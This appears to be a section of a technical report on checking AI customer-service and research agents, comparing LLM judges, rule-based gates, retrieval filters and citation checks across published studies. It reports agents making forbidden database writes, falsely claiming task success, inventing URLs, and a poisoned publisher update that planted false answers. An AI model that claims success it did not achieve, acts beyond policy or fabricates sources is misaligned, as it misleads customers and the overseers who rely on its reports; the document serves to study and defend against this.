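Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared rules and judges on the same customer-service runs. Two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-Bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four gate settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four evaluators scored every run:

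- Native scoring is the benchmark's own method. It compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer.
- The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and returns pass or fail.
- The policy-aware judge is the same model with the company's full policy in its prompt.
- The two-fact rule compares whether the task called for a write, meaning a tool call that changes the database, with whether the trace shows one.

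The two-fact rule has four possible results:

| | The agent made a write | The agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a write | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| The task called for no write | Fail: forbidden write | Pass: correct refusal |

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the database.

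The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored the same run twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Native scoring failed 1,007 runs, and the judge passed 929 of them, which accounts for almost all the disagreement. The human labels support native scoring. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 runs, Im estimates that 40% of runs were failures that the judge passed, and only 2% were successes that it failed. GPT-4.1 was erratic as a judge in Yorke's experiment, whereas this judge was consistent but still often wrong. Getting the same verdict from a judge twice is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

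The labelled sample contained 11 forbidden writes, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. The two-fact rule caught all 11, while the judge and the policy-aware judge passed all of them. Im had shortened long transcripts, so the judges might have missed something in the text that was cut. With full transcripts, the judge still passed 10 and the policy-aware judge still passed all 11.

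The rule's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Im counted a forbidden write only if the benchmark expected no write and the agent made one, which is exactly what the rule tests. The rule also had access to part of the correct answer, and the judges did not. It is more informative that the judges passed almost all of these runs even though they could see the conversation and the tool calls.

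### What the two-fact rule costs

The rule depends on whether a write is expected. The benchmark specifies this for every task, but a real company would have to work it out. Im suggests recording it for each type of request. That isn't enough for the airline, because "please cancel my booking" requires a write if the passenger is eligible and no write if they aren't. The company would need another rule to determine eligibility from the booking and insurance records, and creating that rule would be most of the work.

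The rule also doesn't check what a write contains. If the agent should refund €420 but refunds €240, the run passes because the expected write occurred. The annotators found 53 runs with a wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them, the 11 with a forbidden write and 13 with a required write missing. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule also failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the annotators considered the decision correct.

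None of the four evaluators was good at judging policy compliance. They agreed with the human labels on 60% to 67% of runs, while calling every run compliant would have scored 69%. The annotators also found the question difficult. They initially agreed with each other on 65% of runs, and on 74% after narrowing the question to whether the final state complied.

### A stronger judge

Im then gave larger models the full transcripts of the 120 labelled runs. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much newer reasoning model than the other two. The last column shows agreement with the human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly.

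| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Two-fact rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

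Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini, but its difference from the two-fact rule was not statistically significant. It also caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions about changing the database, ten more than the rule, which is good evidence that a strong judge can find errors that a simple rule can't. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also marked most of the correct runs as failures. A judge's strictness depends heavily on the model and the prompt, so a team should measure it on labelled runs before relying on the judge.

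### Gates that lost the evidence

The gates in Im's study also relied on a model, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the policy and a summary of the conversation and decided whether each proposed write was justified. The four settings were no gate, a gate that only recorded its objections, a gate that sent objections back to the agent for up to two new attempts, and a gate that also blocked the write if those attempts failed.

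Without gates, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). Nearly all were in the airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail. The full set of gates did not reduce forbidden writes by a statistically significant amount. The most encouraging result was for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, where Im found 11 matched pairs in which only the run without gates had a forbidden write and 4 in which only the run with gates did. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the gates seemed to do harm. By the two-fact rule, 17 runs went from success to failure and 4 went from failure to success, but this difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

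The traces suggest that the gate rejected valid requests because its summary of the conversation left out evidence it needed. The gate's model received only the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, and only the last eight if the summary was still too long. In one retail run, a customer asked for a legitimate change to a pending order. The word "pending" came at about character 950 of the tool's response, so the summary left it out. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed the order's status, and then ended the run. In another run, the summary dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The gate rejected valid requests three times, and the agent gave up.

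In retail, 59% of tool responses were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline tasks, which is consistent with the worse results in retail. Im traced the fault in only two runs and did not repeat the experiment with a corrected summary, so it is unclear how much of the overall result the fault explains. The study therefore provides little information about how well a model-based gate would work with complete evidence.

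Both failures were avoidable. If code reads the order's status field directly, a character limit can't cut the status off. A gate that lacks a fact should return *unresolved* and fetch the missing record. Reddy and colleagues' gates, which read the database directly, worked better and raised task success on the same airline benchmark.

### Cheap classifiers against judges

Advani's study of false success, where an agent claims a success that the database contradicts, also included small text classifiers as an alternative to rules and judges. Advani trained them on runs with known outcomes. The classifiers count words and word pairs, give rarer ones more weight, and learn which combinations tend to accompany false success. They are statistical models, so they are not rule-based checks, but they give the same verdict on the same input and take about a millisecond per run, compared with about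 four seconds for a judge.

On τ²-Bench tasks that were not in the training data, the classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.83. The best judge reached 0.64, and giving it the full task specification did not help.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. The classifiers and judges received only the sequence of calls. The best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. In a typical false success, the agent made many calls that read data and none that changed anything, then claimed the task was complete. A fixed rule could catch this pattern on any task known to require a change.

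Advani's most striking comparison is misleading, though. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, the classifier found 72% of false successes with a reported precision of 50%, and the judge found 13% with a reported precision of 58%. These figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and about 45% of the judge's (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the scores of 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge are the fairer comparison, and they still clearly favour the classifier.

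Half of the runs the classifiers flagged at the 10% level were fine. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to around 0.8. Rewriting honest messages in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases. These classifiers are useful for choosing which runs a person should review first, but not for blocking actions.

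Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a judge with the opposite bias from Im's. They gave Mistral-24B, an open model, 660 runs from τ-bench without any examples or calibration, and it labeled 99% of them failures. About 90% of the runs really had failed, so its accuracy would look high. But ranking the runs by the judge's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.43, no better than guessing. Ranking them by number of steps gave 0.72.

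They attribute this partly to how the runs end. Success depends on the final state of the database, and both successful and failed runs can end with the agent politely handing the customer to a person. Counting steps isn't a dependable check either, as its score fell to 0.59 on retail tasks. It is still a useful baseline, because a judge that can't beat it adds little.

### Dividing the work

Judges are still necessary because many policies concern what people said. *PolicyGuard* (2026) makes this case for customer service, where an agent may have to offer the customer certain options or get their agreement before acting. A rule that searches for "yes" would miss "go ahead, then" and accept "yes, but what's the fee?". *PolicyGuard* instead has a model read the whole conversation before each write call. If something required is missing, the model blocks the call and tells the agent what to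 ask next.

*R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, combines a model judge with code. It uses code to check whether a tool call succeeded and whether the customer had consented. The model reads the free text, for example to find out whether the agent promised a guarantee, but it can't override the recorded facts. If the agent registers a customer who has not consented, code records the violation without input from a model.

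*Think Before You Act* (2026) splits the decision to allow a write call into yes/no questions and a fixed logical expression that combines the answers. A model first derives both from the policy. Before each write call, a reviewing model answers the questions with the help of code that computes facts such as totals and elapsed time from the records. The expression then determines whether the call can go ahead.

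For the airline's economy tickets, the expression could be:

may cancel = booked within 24 hours OR airline cancelled the flight OR (insured AND reason covered)

Code can check everything except "reason covered", which goes to a judge. The customer with booking R7 wrote only "I can't travel on Friday", so the judge should answer "not stated". The gate then returns *unresolved*, and the agent asks for the reason. If the customer replies, "My doctor says I mustn't fly", the judge can answer yes. A mistake by the judge can't get an uninsured passenger a refund, because code checks insurance separately.

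Suppose the customer instead replies, "My sister is ill and I have to look after her." Whether the insurance covers this may depend on wording that two careful readers would interpret differently, as Im's annotators often did with the benchmark's policies. A person should decide, and the airline should add the decision to its policy so that the judge can apply it next time.

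## Checking what was retrieved

A gate can apply the fare policy correctly only if it has the right policy text. The airline's agent gets that text by searching, and a search can return the wrong text without raising an error.

Most pipelines search in the same way. Ahead of time, software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the agent searches, the same model turns the query into a vector, and the software scores each passage by cosine similarity:

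similarity = (query · passage) / (length of query vector × length of passage vector)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The harness puts the highest-scoring passages, often three to five, into the model's input. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. Developers call the whole technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

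A passage's retrieval score mostly reflects its subject matter. A passage can score highly even if it doesn't answer the question, isn't in force, or concerns the wrong customer, so each of these needs its own check.

| Failure | Check | Where it runs | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document answers the question | Minimum number of results, score threshold | After the search | Search once more in other words, then abstain |
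| The search misses the right passage | Test questions with known source documents | After every rebuild of the search index | Keep the old index and alert a developer |
| The passage is superseded or withdrawn | Date and version filter, retraction lookup | Before scoring, and again before use | Fetch the current version by document number |
| The passage belongs to another customer or product | Scope and permission match | Before scoring | Drop it, and ask the customer if the product is unclear |
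| The source is unreliable | List of approved sources | When a document enters the collection, or after a web search | Drop it |
| The text is cut off or garbled | Required fields, length, record count, parse test | When a document enters the collection, and when a tool returns | Fetch the rest, or send it to a person |

Requiring a minimum number of results catches a problem only when the index is nearly empty or a filter has removed most of the candidates. Otherwise, a similarity search returns enough passages to pass the check, even if the nearest ones are far from the query.

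### Answers that the search misses

During a run, code usually can't tell whether the documents lack an answer or the search failed to find it. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives an example with two queries about the same pregnant patient. The query that mentioned "severe nausea" retrieved a treatment section with named drugs. The query that used the clinical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", retrieved the definition section of the same source and a student exercise, and the answer named no drug.

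When a task needs many documents, the search can miss a large share of them. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) gave a small model 63 research questions and a collection that contained every paper it needed. The search found fewer than half of those papers.

The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* from LlamaIndex, a popular retrieval toolkit, recommends running a query with a known answer after each deployment. The same test should fail if the index is too small or was built with a different embedding model. This catches a broken index, but not a search that fails because a customer's wording differs from the documents'. A second search using the documents' vocabulary may help in that case.

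### Why a similarity threshold is weak

A common defence against missing answers is to reject a search when its best score is below a threshold. Take an invented set of 100 questions, of which the documents answer 80:

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unanswerable questions | 15 | 5 |
| 80 answerable questions | 12 | 68 |

The threshold rejects 75% of the unanswerable questions (its recall), but only 15 of its 27 rejections are correct, a precision of 56%. It also blocks 15% of the questions the agent could have answered. Precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If only 5 in 100 were unanswerable, the same threshold would stop about 4 of them along with about 14 answerable ones, and its precision would fall to 21%.

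Real thresholds can do worse, depending on why the question is unanswerable. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested a threshold on 300 questions, setting it to let through about 90% of answerable ones. It rejected 88% of questions on subjects the collection did not cover, but only 28% of unanswerable questions on subjects it did cover. If the 20 unanswerable questions in the example above were all on covered subjects, this threshold would stop about 6 of them, along with about 7 of the 80 answerable questions.

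A question about refunds for a sick relative is very similar to a passage about refunds for a sick passenger, even if the passage doesn't mention relatives. The models in the experiment also declined many questions without the threshold. Adding it raised the refusal rate for on-topic unanswerable questions by 3 to 7 percentage points but lowered the share of correct answers by 2 to 8 points, which seems a poor trade for most uses.

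Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *MAM-AI*, about 20% of the candidate passages held complete, specific information. A threshold of 0.50 kept 90% of these useful passages, but they made up only 26% of everything it kept. A threshold of 0.60 raised the useful share to 41% but removed three-quarters of the useful passages. A team also can't copy a threshold from another system. *GuidedRAG* (2026) recommends 0.83, which kept most passages for answerable questions and 19% to 28% for questions about things that did not exist. In *MAM-AI*, a threshold of 0.60 already removed 89% of passages.

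*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compared 11 search methods on 28 datasets. On questions that required logical reasoning, the top score was a weak predictor of whether the search had found anything relevant (AUROC 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing). It recommends using the gap between the top score and a lower one, such as the 25th, because a good match should stand out from the rest. When a system answered only the half of the questions with the largest gaps, 68.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 64.5% when it answered the half with the highest top scores and 63.5% when it answered every question.

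The gap between the top passage's score and the others' takes little compute to calculate, but it isn't reliably better than the plain score. In *MAM-AI*, the gap was the worst signal tested, with an AUROC of 0.57, while the plain score reached about 0.7. A later paper, *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), found that the ranking of several such signals reversed between two standard question sets. A team that wants a threshold has to set it on its own labelled questions, and should probably use it to trigger a second search rather than to block an answer.

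### Letting the model judge whether it has enough

Instead of using a score, a pipeline can ask the model whether the passages are sufficient and let it search again if they aren't. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 27 models with the documentation of the video game *Minecraft*. The search covered pages up to March 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features documented only later. For those, the correct response was to admit that the information was missing.

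Compared with no search, a single search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations (a configuration is a model with its reasoning mode on or off). Letting the model judge the passages and request up to two more searches then lowered the rate in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the query and reordering the results with a second model, which are also common ways to improve search, reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. One plausible explanation is that more text on the right subject makes a guess look better supported.

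The harness needs to enforce a limit on repeat searches. A second search makes most sense when code can detect a reason for it, such as the version filter having removed every result.

The wording of an abstention matters too. One model was asked about copper horse armor, which the game had added after the cutoff. It replied that no such item existed and that it would give zero protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no grounds for the denial. An airline's agent could make the same mistake about a fare launched last week. A fixed message such as "I can't find this in the fare rules dated up to 1 March" avoids this mistake.

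### Superseded versions and retracted papers

When an airline changes a refund period from 30 days to 60, the old and new passages are almost the same text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this kind of amendment to show that similarity can't separate versions, since both score nearly the same against any question about the period. A version filter uses the documents' metadata instead:

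valid from ≤ date that matters < valid until

If 30 of 100 candidate passages are superseded and their dates are right, the filter removes exactly those 30, so its precision and recall are both 100%. If three of the old passages have no end date, they pass as current and recall drops to 90%. The filter should return *unresolved* for a passage without a start date, and publishing a new policy should require entering an end date for the old one. The filter should also run before scoring, because otherwise old versions can take all five places in the results and nothing is left after it removes them.

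The date that matters may be in the past. Booking R7 was made three weeks ago, so if the airline changed its policy last week, the earlier version may still apply to the ticket. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives a similar example from software, a question about a function in Node.js 15.14.0. Ordinary search also returns passages from version 16.20.2, where the function is deprecated, so a rule that always picks the newest document would give the wrong answer. On the paper's test questions, a system that organises documents by version answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. That system does more than filter, so the gain is only a rough guide to what a filter alone would achieve.

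Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from bad documents more directly in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They gave three models 144 questions about changing facts, along with documents containing the answers, then added misleading documents. "Wrong-scope" documents answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the user asked about the world.

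| Model | Correct documents only | With outdated documents | With outdated and wrong-scope documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.8% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 63.9% | 61.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.2% | 56.8% | 51.4% |

A perfect version filter would thus have recovered six or seven percentage points of accuracy, and about 30% or more of the answers would still have been wrong. When both kinds of misleading document were present, having a model screen the documents first lowered accuracy for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen and raised it only for GLM.

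The models also relied heavily on dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A date filter has the same weakness, because a website can republish an old article under a new date. The airline can take the dates of its own policies from its register of published versions.

Retractions are easy to miss because they often appear in a separate notice while copies of the paper stay unchanged. Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted rarely helps. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models described them as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases.

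Tools that can search do better, but they still include retracted articles without a warning. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on the topics of 15 retracted articles. The tools included the retracted article without a warning for between 2 and 8 of the 15 topics, and the three tools built for research did so for 6 to 8. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers, so the tools may well miss more retractions among less famous ones. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o used retracted stem-cell papers in 74 of 93 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of those. Each question stated a retracted paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so ChatGPT-4o was very likely to use the paper, but it should still have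 mentioned the retraction.

The harness can check for retractions with a simple lookup of the article's identifier in the Retraction Watch Database or PubMed, the two sources that MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* recommends. It should repeat the lookup whenever the agent uses the article, because a retraction may come years after the article entered the collection. Retraction checks can miss uploaded PDFs, as Tay notes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. If a file has no identifier that code can look up, the result is *unresolved*.

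### Wrong customer, wrong product, wrong source

Scope filters work like version filters. Each passage has fields such as product, region and customer number, and the search covers only passages whose fields match. LlamaIndex suggests that a model can derive the filter from the user's question. This is reasonable for a product, where a mistake leads to a poor answer, but dangerous for a customer number, because a customer could get someone else's records by typing that person's name. The harness should take the customer number from the login and apply it to every search, and the agent should not be able to change it.

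Restricting an agent to approved sources matters most when it searches the open web. Hu and colleagues added old republished articles and fabricated claims to their document set, under invented and suspicious web addresses. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell to 43.1%, and to 34.0% when the addresses were hidden. A model that screened the documents did help here, raising accuracy to 57.6% with the addresses visible. A list of approved addresses would have removed all of these documents without a model, but it would also exclude any good source missing from it.

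The list offers no protection if an approved source is corrupt. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis simulated a publisher whose validly signed update contained false passages aimed at 30 questions that a model had answered correctly. After the update, the model answered none of them correctly. In 14 cases it gave the planted answer, and 13 of those cases also passed the similarity threshold and two later checks on the answer.

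### Text that arrives incomplete

Tools often return only the first part of a long result. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) studied 142 failed runs in five simulated workplaces. In the medical workplace, the tool for patient records returned a partial list by default, and agents treated it as the full history. For each of the three models tested, at least 90% of the failures in that workplace were failures to find all the necessary data.

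The check compares the number of records received with the number that exist. Song and colleagues changed the tool to report both. Together with their other changes, this cut GPT-4.1's failures from incomplete retrieval from 10 to 0 in 30 medical tasks. Four tasks then failed because the fuller data used up the limit on text or turns, so a pipeline that fetches every record also needs limits high enough to handle them.

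Documents need similar tests when they enter the collection. A passage from the fare policy should have a clause number, a version and a start date, and a fare table should have the same number of columns in every row. A passage that stops mid-sentence may have lost an exception such as "unless the passenger is insured". Cutting text to save space can also make citations less reliable. When Chaganti showed the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%.

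### Recomputing values from tool output

An agent can also fetch complete, correct data and then pick the wrong item from it. Song and colleagues found errors of this kind with GPT-4.1. A third were wrong comparisons, such as which products cost less than a limit. Wrong calculations and wrong picks, such as the most expensive item, made up a quarter each, and the rest were sorting errors. The model consistently got the same operations right when it received only the relevant numbers, so the researchers attribute the errors to the clutter of a long conversation. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but code can do this arithmetic with very little computation.

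Suppose a customer wants the cheapest direct flight to Rome on Saturday. The agent proposes a flight and states the conditions as data (destination, date, direct). Code then tests whether

price of the proposed flight = lowest price among returned flights that meet the conditions

Comparing prices instead of flight numbers keeps the check from wrongly rejecting a flight when two flights cost the same. If the check does reject a flight, the harness can send the agent the flight that code found.

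Song and colleagues built the computation into the tools, so a product search, for example, also returned the items sorted by price. With all their changes in place, errors in processing tool output fell from 5 to 1 in 30 retail tasks and from 5 to 2 in 30 airline tasks. The success rate across all five workplaces rose by 7 percentage points on tasks the researchers had not studied beforehand.

The check has to verify the record count before recomputing the cheapest flight, because recomputing only works on a complete list and the cheapest flight may be on the second page of results. Code also can't determine whether "cheapest" includes the fee for a suitcase. If the customer mentioned luggage and the search returned no baggage fees, the check should return *unresolved*, and the agent should look up the fees before it recommends a flight.

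## Checking citations

Once the airline's agent has the right policy text, it drafts an answer and attaches citations. The customer is unlikely to open the cited document, so a bad citation can look exactly like a good one. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) ranks citation errors by how hard they are to detect. References that do not exist are the easiest, followed by real references with wrong details, and the hardest are accurate references that do not support the claim.

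A pipeline can turn this ranking into five checks, which start with exact comparison and end with interpretation.

| Check | What code compares | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| The marker points to a supplied passage | The cited identifier with the passages in the trace | It can't tell whether the agent used the passage |
| The address or identifier resolves | The server's response, then a web archive | Paywalls and sites that block software |
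| Title, authors and year match | The reference with a registry's record | Real works that no registry lists |
| The quoted words appear in the source | The quotation with the cited text | Paraphrases |
| The source supports the claim | Numbers and fields such as fare class | Everything that depends on meaning |

It makes sense to run the checks in this order because the early ones take little computation and the later ones need a document to work on. An agent that cites only its own company's documents can skip the web address and registry checks. The version filter at retrieval catches outdated documents, which none of these five checks can detect.

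### Citations to something the agent never received

If the model's interface returns citations as structured data, code can read them directly. Otherwise it has to find them in the text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) describes a parser that does this for Markdown reports. It standardizes line endings and spaces, removes code blocks (where brackets mean something else), and then collects numbered references, footnotes, links and bare web addresses. A range such as "1–3" becomes three citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. This is a guess about what the writer meant, so a sentence can count as cited when the model had no source for it.

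The check itself is one line:

cited identifier ∈ identifiers of the passages supplied in this run

The harness builds the list of retrieved pages from the trace. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of research agents, does this and discards any cited address that is not on the list. It also takes each page's text from the trace instead of downloading it again, which avoids paywalls and pages that have changed since the run.

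One of their systems, MS-Agent, sometimes cited another agent's note by its internal number, which means nothing to a reader. Each note stores the addresses of its sources, so code can replace the number with those addresses before the report goes out.

The list should also record how much of each source the agent received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, another of the systems, the agent that writes the report can request a list of page titles and addresses, so it can cite a page after seeing only its title. When it does, the harness can fetch the page and have the agent check the sentence that cites it against the page's text.

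This check cannot examine a statement that has no citation. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied four chat platforms and found claims that came from search results the answer did not cite. Code can list the sentences without a citation marker, but a judge has to decide which of them need one, since a sentence like "Thank you for your message" does not.

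### Dead and invented addresses

A model with web search can still produce a URL that it never retrieved. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) measured how often this happens, using two sets of questions. For the first, they took existing answers by ten models and agents to 100 research questions from the DRBench benchmark. For the second, they put questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 expert questions in 32 fields, to three newer models and collected 168,021 URLs. The paper reports 53,090 URLs for the first set, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. The larger number may include other models in the benchmark.

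Code first requests each cited address and records any error or failure to respond. Rao and colleagues leave out error 403 (access refused), because it usually means a site blocks automated visitors. If an address fails, code then searches for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed and is now dead. If it holds none, Rao and colleagues count the address as invented.

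| Model or agent | Addresses | Did not resolve | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
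| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented. Invented and dead addresses seem to need different repairs. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once existed, so a fresher search index would help. None of the broken links from the four GPT-4 models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models wrote addresses without retrieving them.

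On ExpertQA, 4.2% of the URLs Gemini 2.5 Pro gave did not resolve, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate varied by subject, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but that seems unjustified because their method counts a real page as invented if nobody archived it, which raises the rates. Leaving out pages that refused requests hardly lowers them, because 99.7% of a sample of those pages existed when the researchers opened them in a full browser. A log entry for this check should read "no archived copy found" instead of "invented".

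Onweller and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that 94% to 100% of the links from the commercial models worked. They also took some of their questions from DRBench, but they added others and used their own search agent, so the two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. In any case, comparing each address with the trace should catch most invented links without any web requests.

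### Correcting links during the run

Rao and colleagues also turned their procedure into a tool of 83 lines of Python, called urlhealth, which an agent can call while it writes. In this report's terms, its four results are:

- *Pass* if the page loads.
- *Reject* as dead if the server returns error 404 (page not found) and the archive holds a copy.
- *Reject* as probably invented if the server returns 404 and the archive holds no copy.
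- *Unresolved* for every other error or a failed connection.

Three models with access to the tool answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions, checking and replacing their own links over several rounds. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The final rates are more informative than the size of the drop, since GPT-5.1 started at only 8.5% in the main study. In a second breakdown in the paper, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses fall in the two reject categories, probably because that breakdown counts every address the model proposed, including those it later replaced. The experiment also did not test whether the new links supported the claims, so a model can pass this check by replacing an invented address with any page that loads.

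Between 10% and 20% of the links stayed unresolved, mostly because of paywalls, rate limits and bot blocking. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from the earlier ExpertQA answers in a full browser. Of these, 89% were live or belonged to a working site that denied access, and 11% were dead. A pipeline that rejected every unresolved link would therefore block about eight good links, many of them to academic publishers, for each dead one.

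A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse with the same tool. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links still did not work, and 48 invented addresses remained. The weakness is that the model decides what to do after the tool rejects an address. The harness can instead keep a list of rejected addresses, refuse any answer that contains one, and delete the citation (or the whole claim) after two or three failed attempts.

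### Matching a reference to a registry

Scholarly references often have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article. Testing whether the DOI resolves is quick but catches few faulty references. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of 2,526 references, this test alone detected 22% of the faulty ones. Many faulty references have no DOI, and others combine a working DOI with another paper's title or authors.

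A fuller check compares the reference with a registry, such as Crossref for articles with a DOI or PubMed for medicine:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, year, venue and identifier.
2. Look up the identifier. If there is none, search for the title.
3. Normalise the reference and the registry's record, then compare them field by field.
4. Return *pass* if the fields match, *reject* if the identifier belongs to a different work, and *unresolved* if the registry has no record.

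A mismatch in one field, such as a wrong page number, needs correction but does not mean the work is invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives workable rules for comparing citation fields.

| Field | Normalisation | Condition for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Lower case, without formatting commands and braces | Identical text |
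| Authors | Lower case, without accents | Same surname for the first author |
| Year | None | Same four digits |
| Journal or conference | Table of known abbreviations and variants | Same venue |
| DOI | Lower case, without the web prefix | Identical text |
| Pages | One format for ranges | Identical text |

These rules settled 93.6% of about 23,000 field comparisons, and an LLM judge handled the rest. Comparing only the first author is lenient. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. About a quarter of the new failures were only differences in how a name was written, such as the position of the "Ó" in "Ó Séaghdha". A paper's preprint and journal versions can also have different years, so a match with either should count.

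*Hallucination Detector* (2026) handles partial matches by combining the similarity of all fields into one score and sorting references into verified, partial and likely hallucinated. The tool also displays the score for each field, which is more useful to whoever corrects the reference, because a reference with a perfect title and a wrong author can still get a high combined score.

Registry records can also be used to correct references. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search for the reference data of 931 papers, and 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. That share rose to 78.3% when code looked up each paper in a registry and gave the model the record so it could revise its entry. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the lookup started from the paper's known address or identifier and the researchers had used the same lookup tool to compile many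 of the correct answers.

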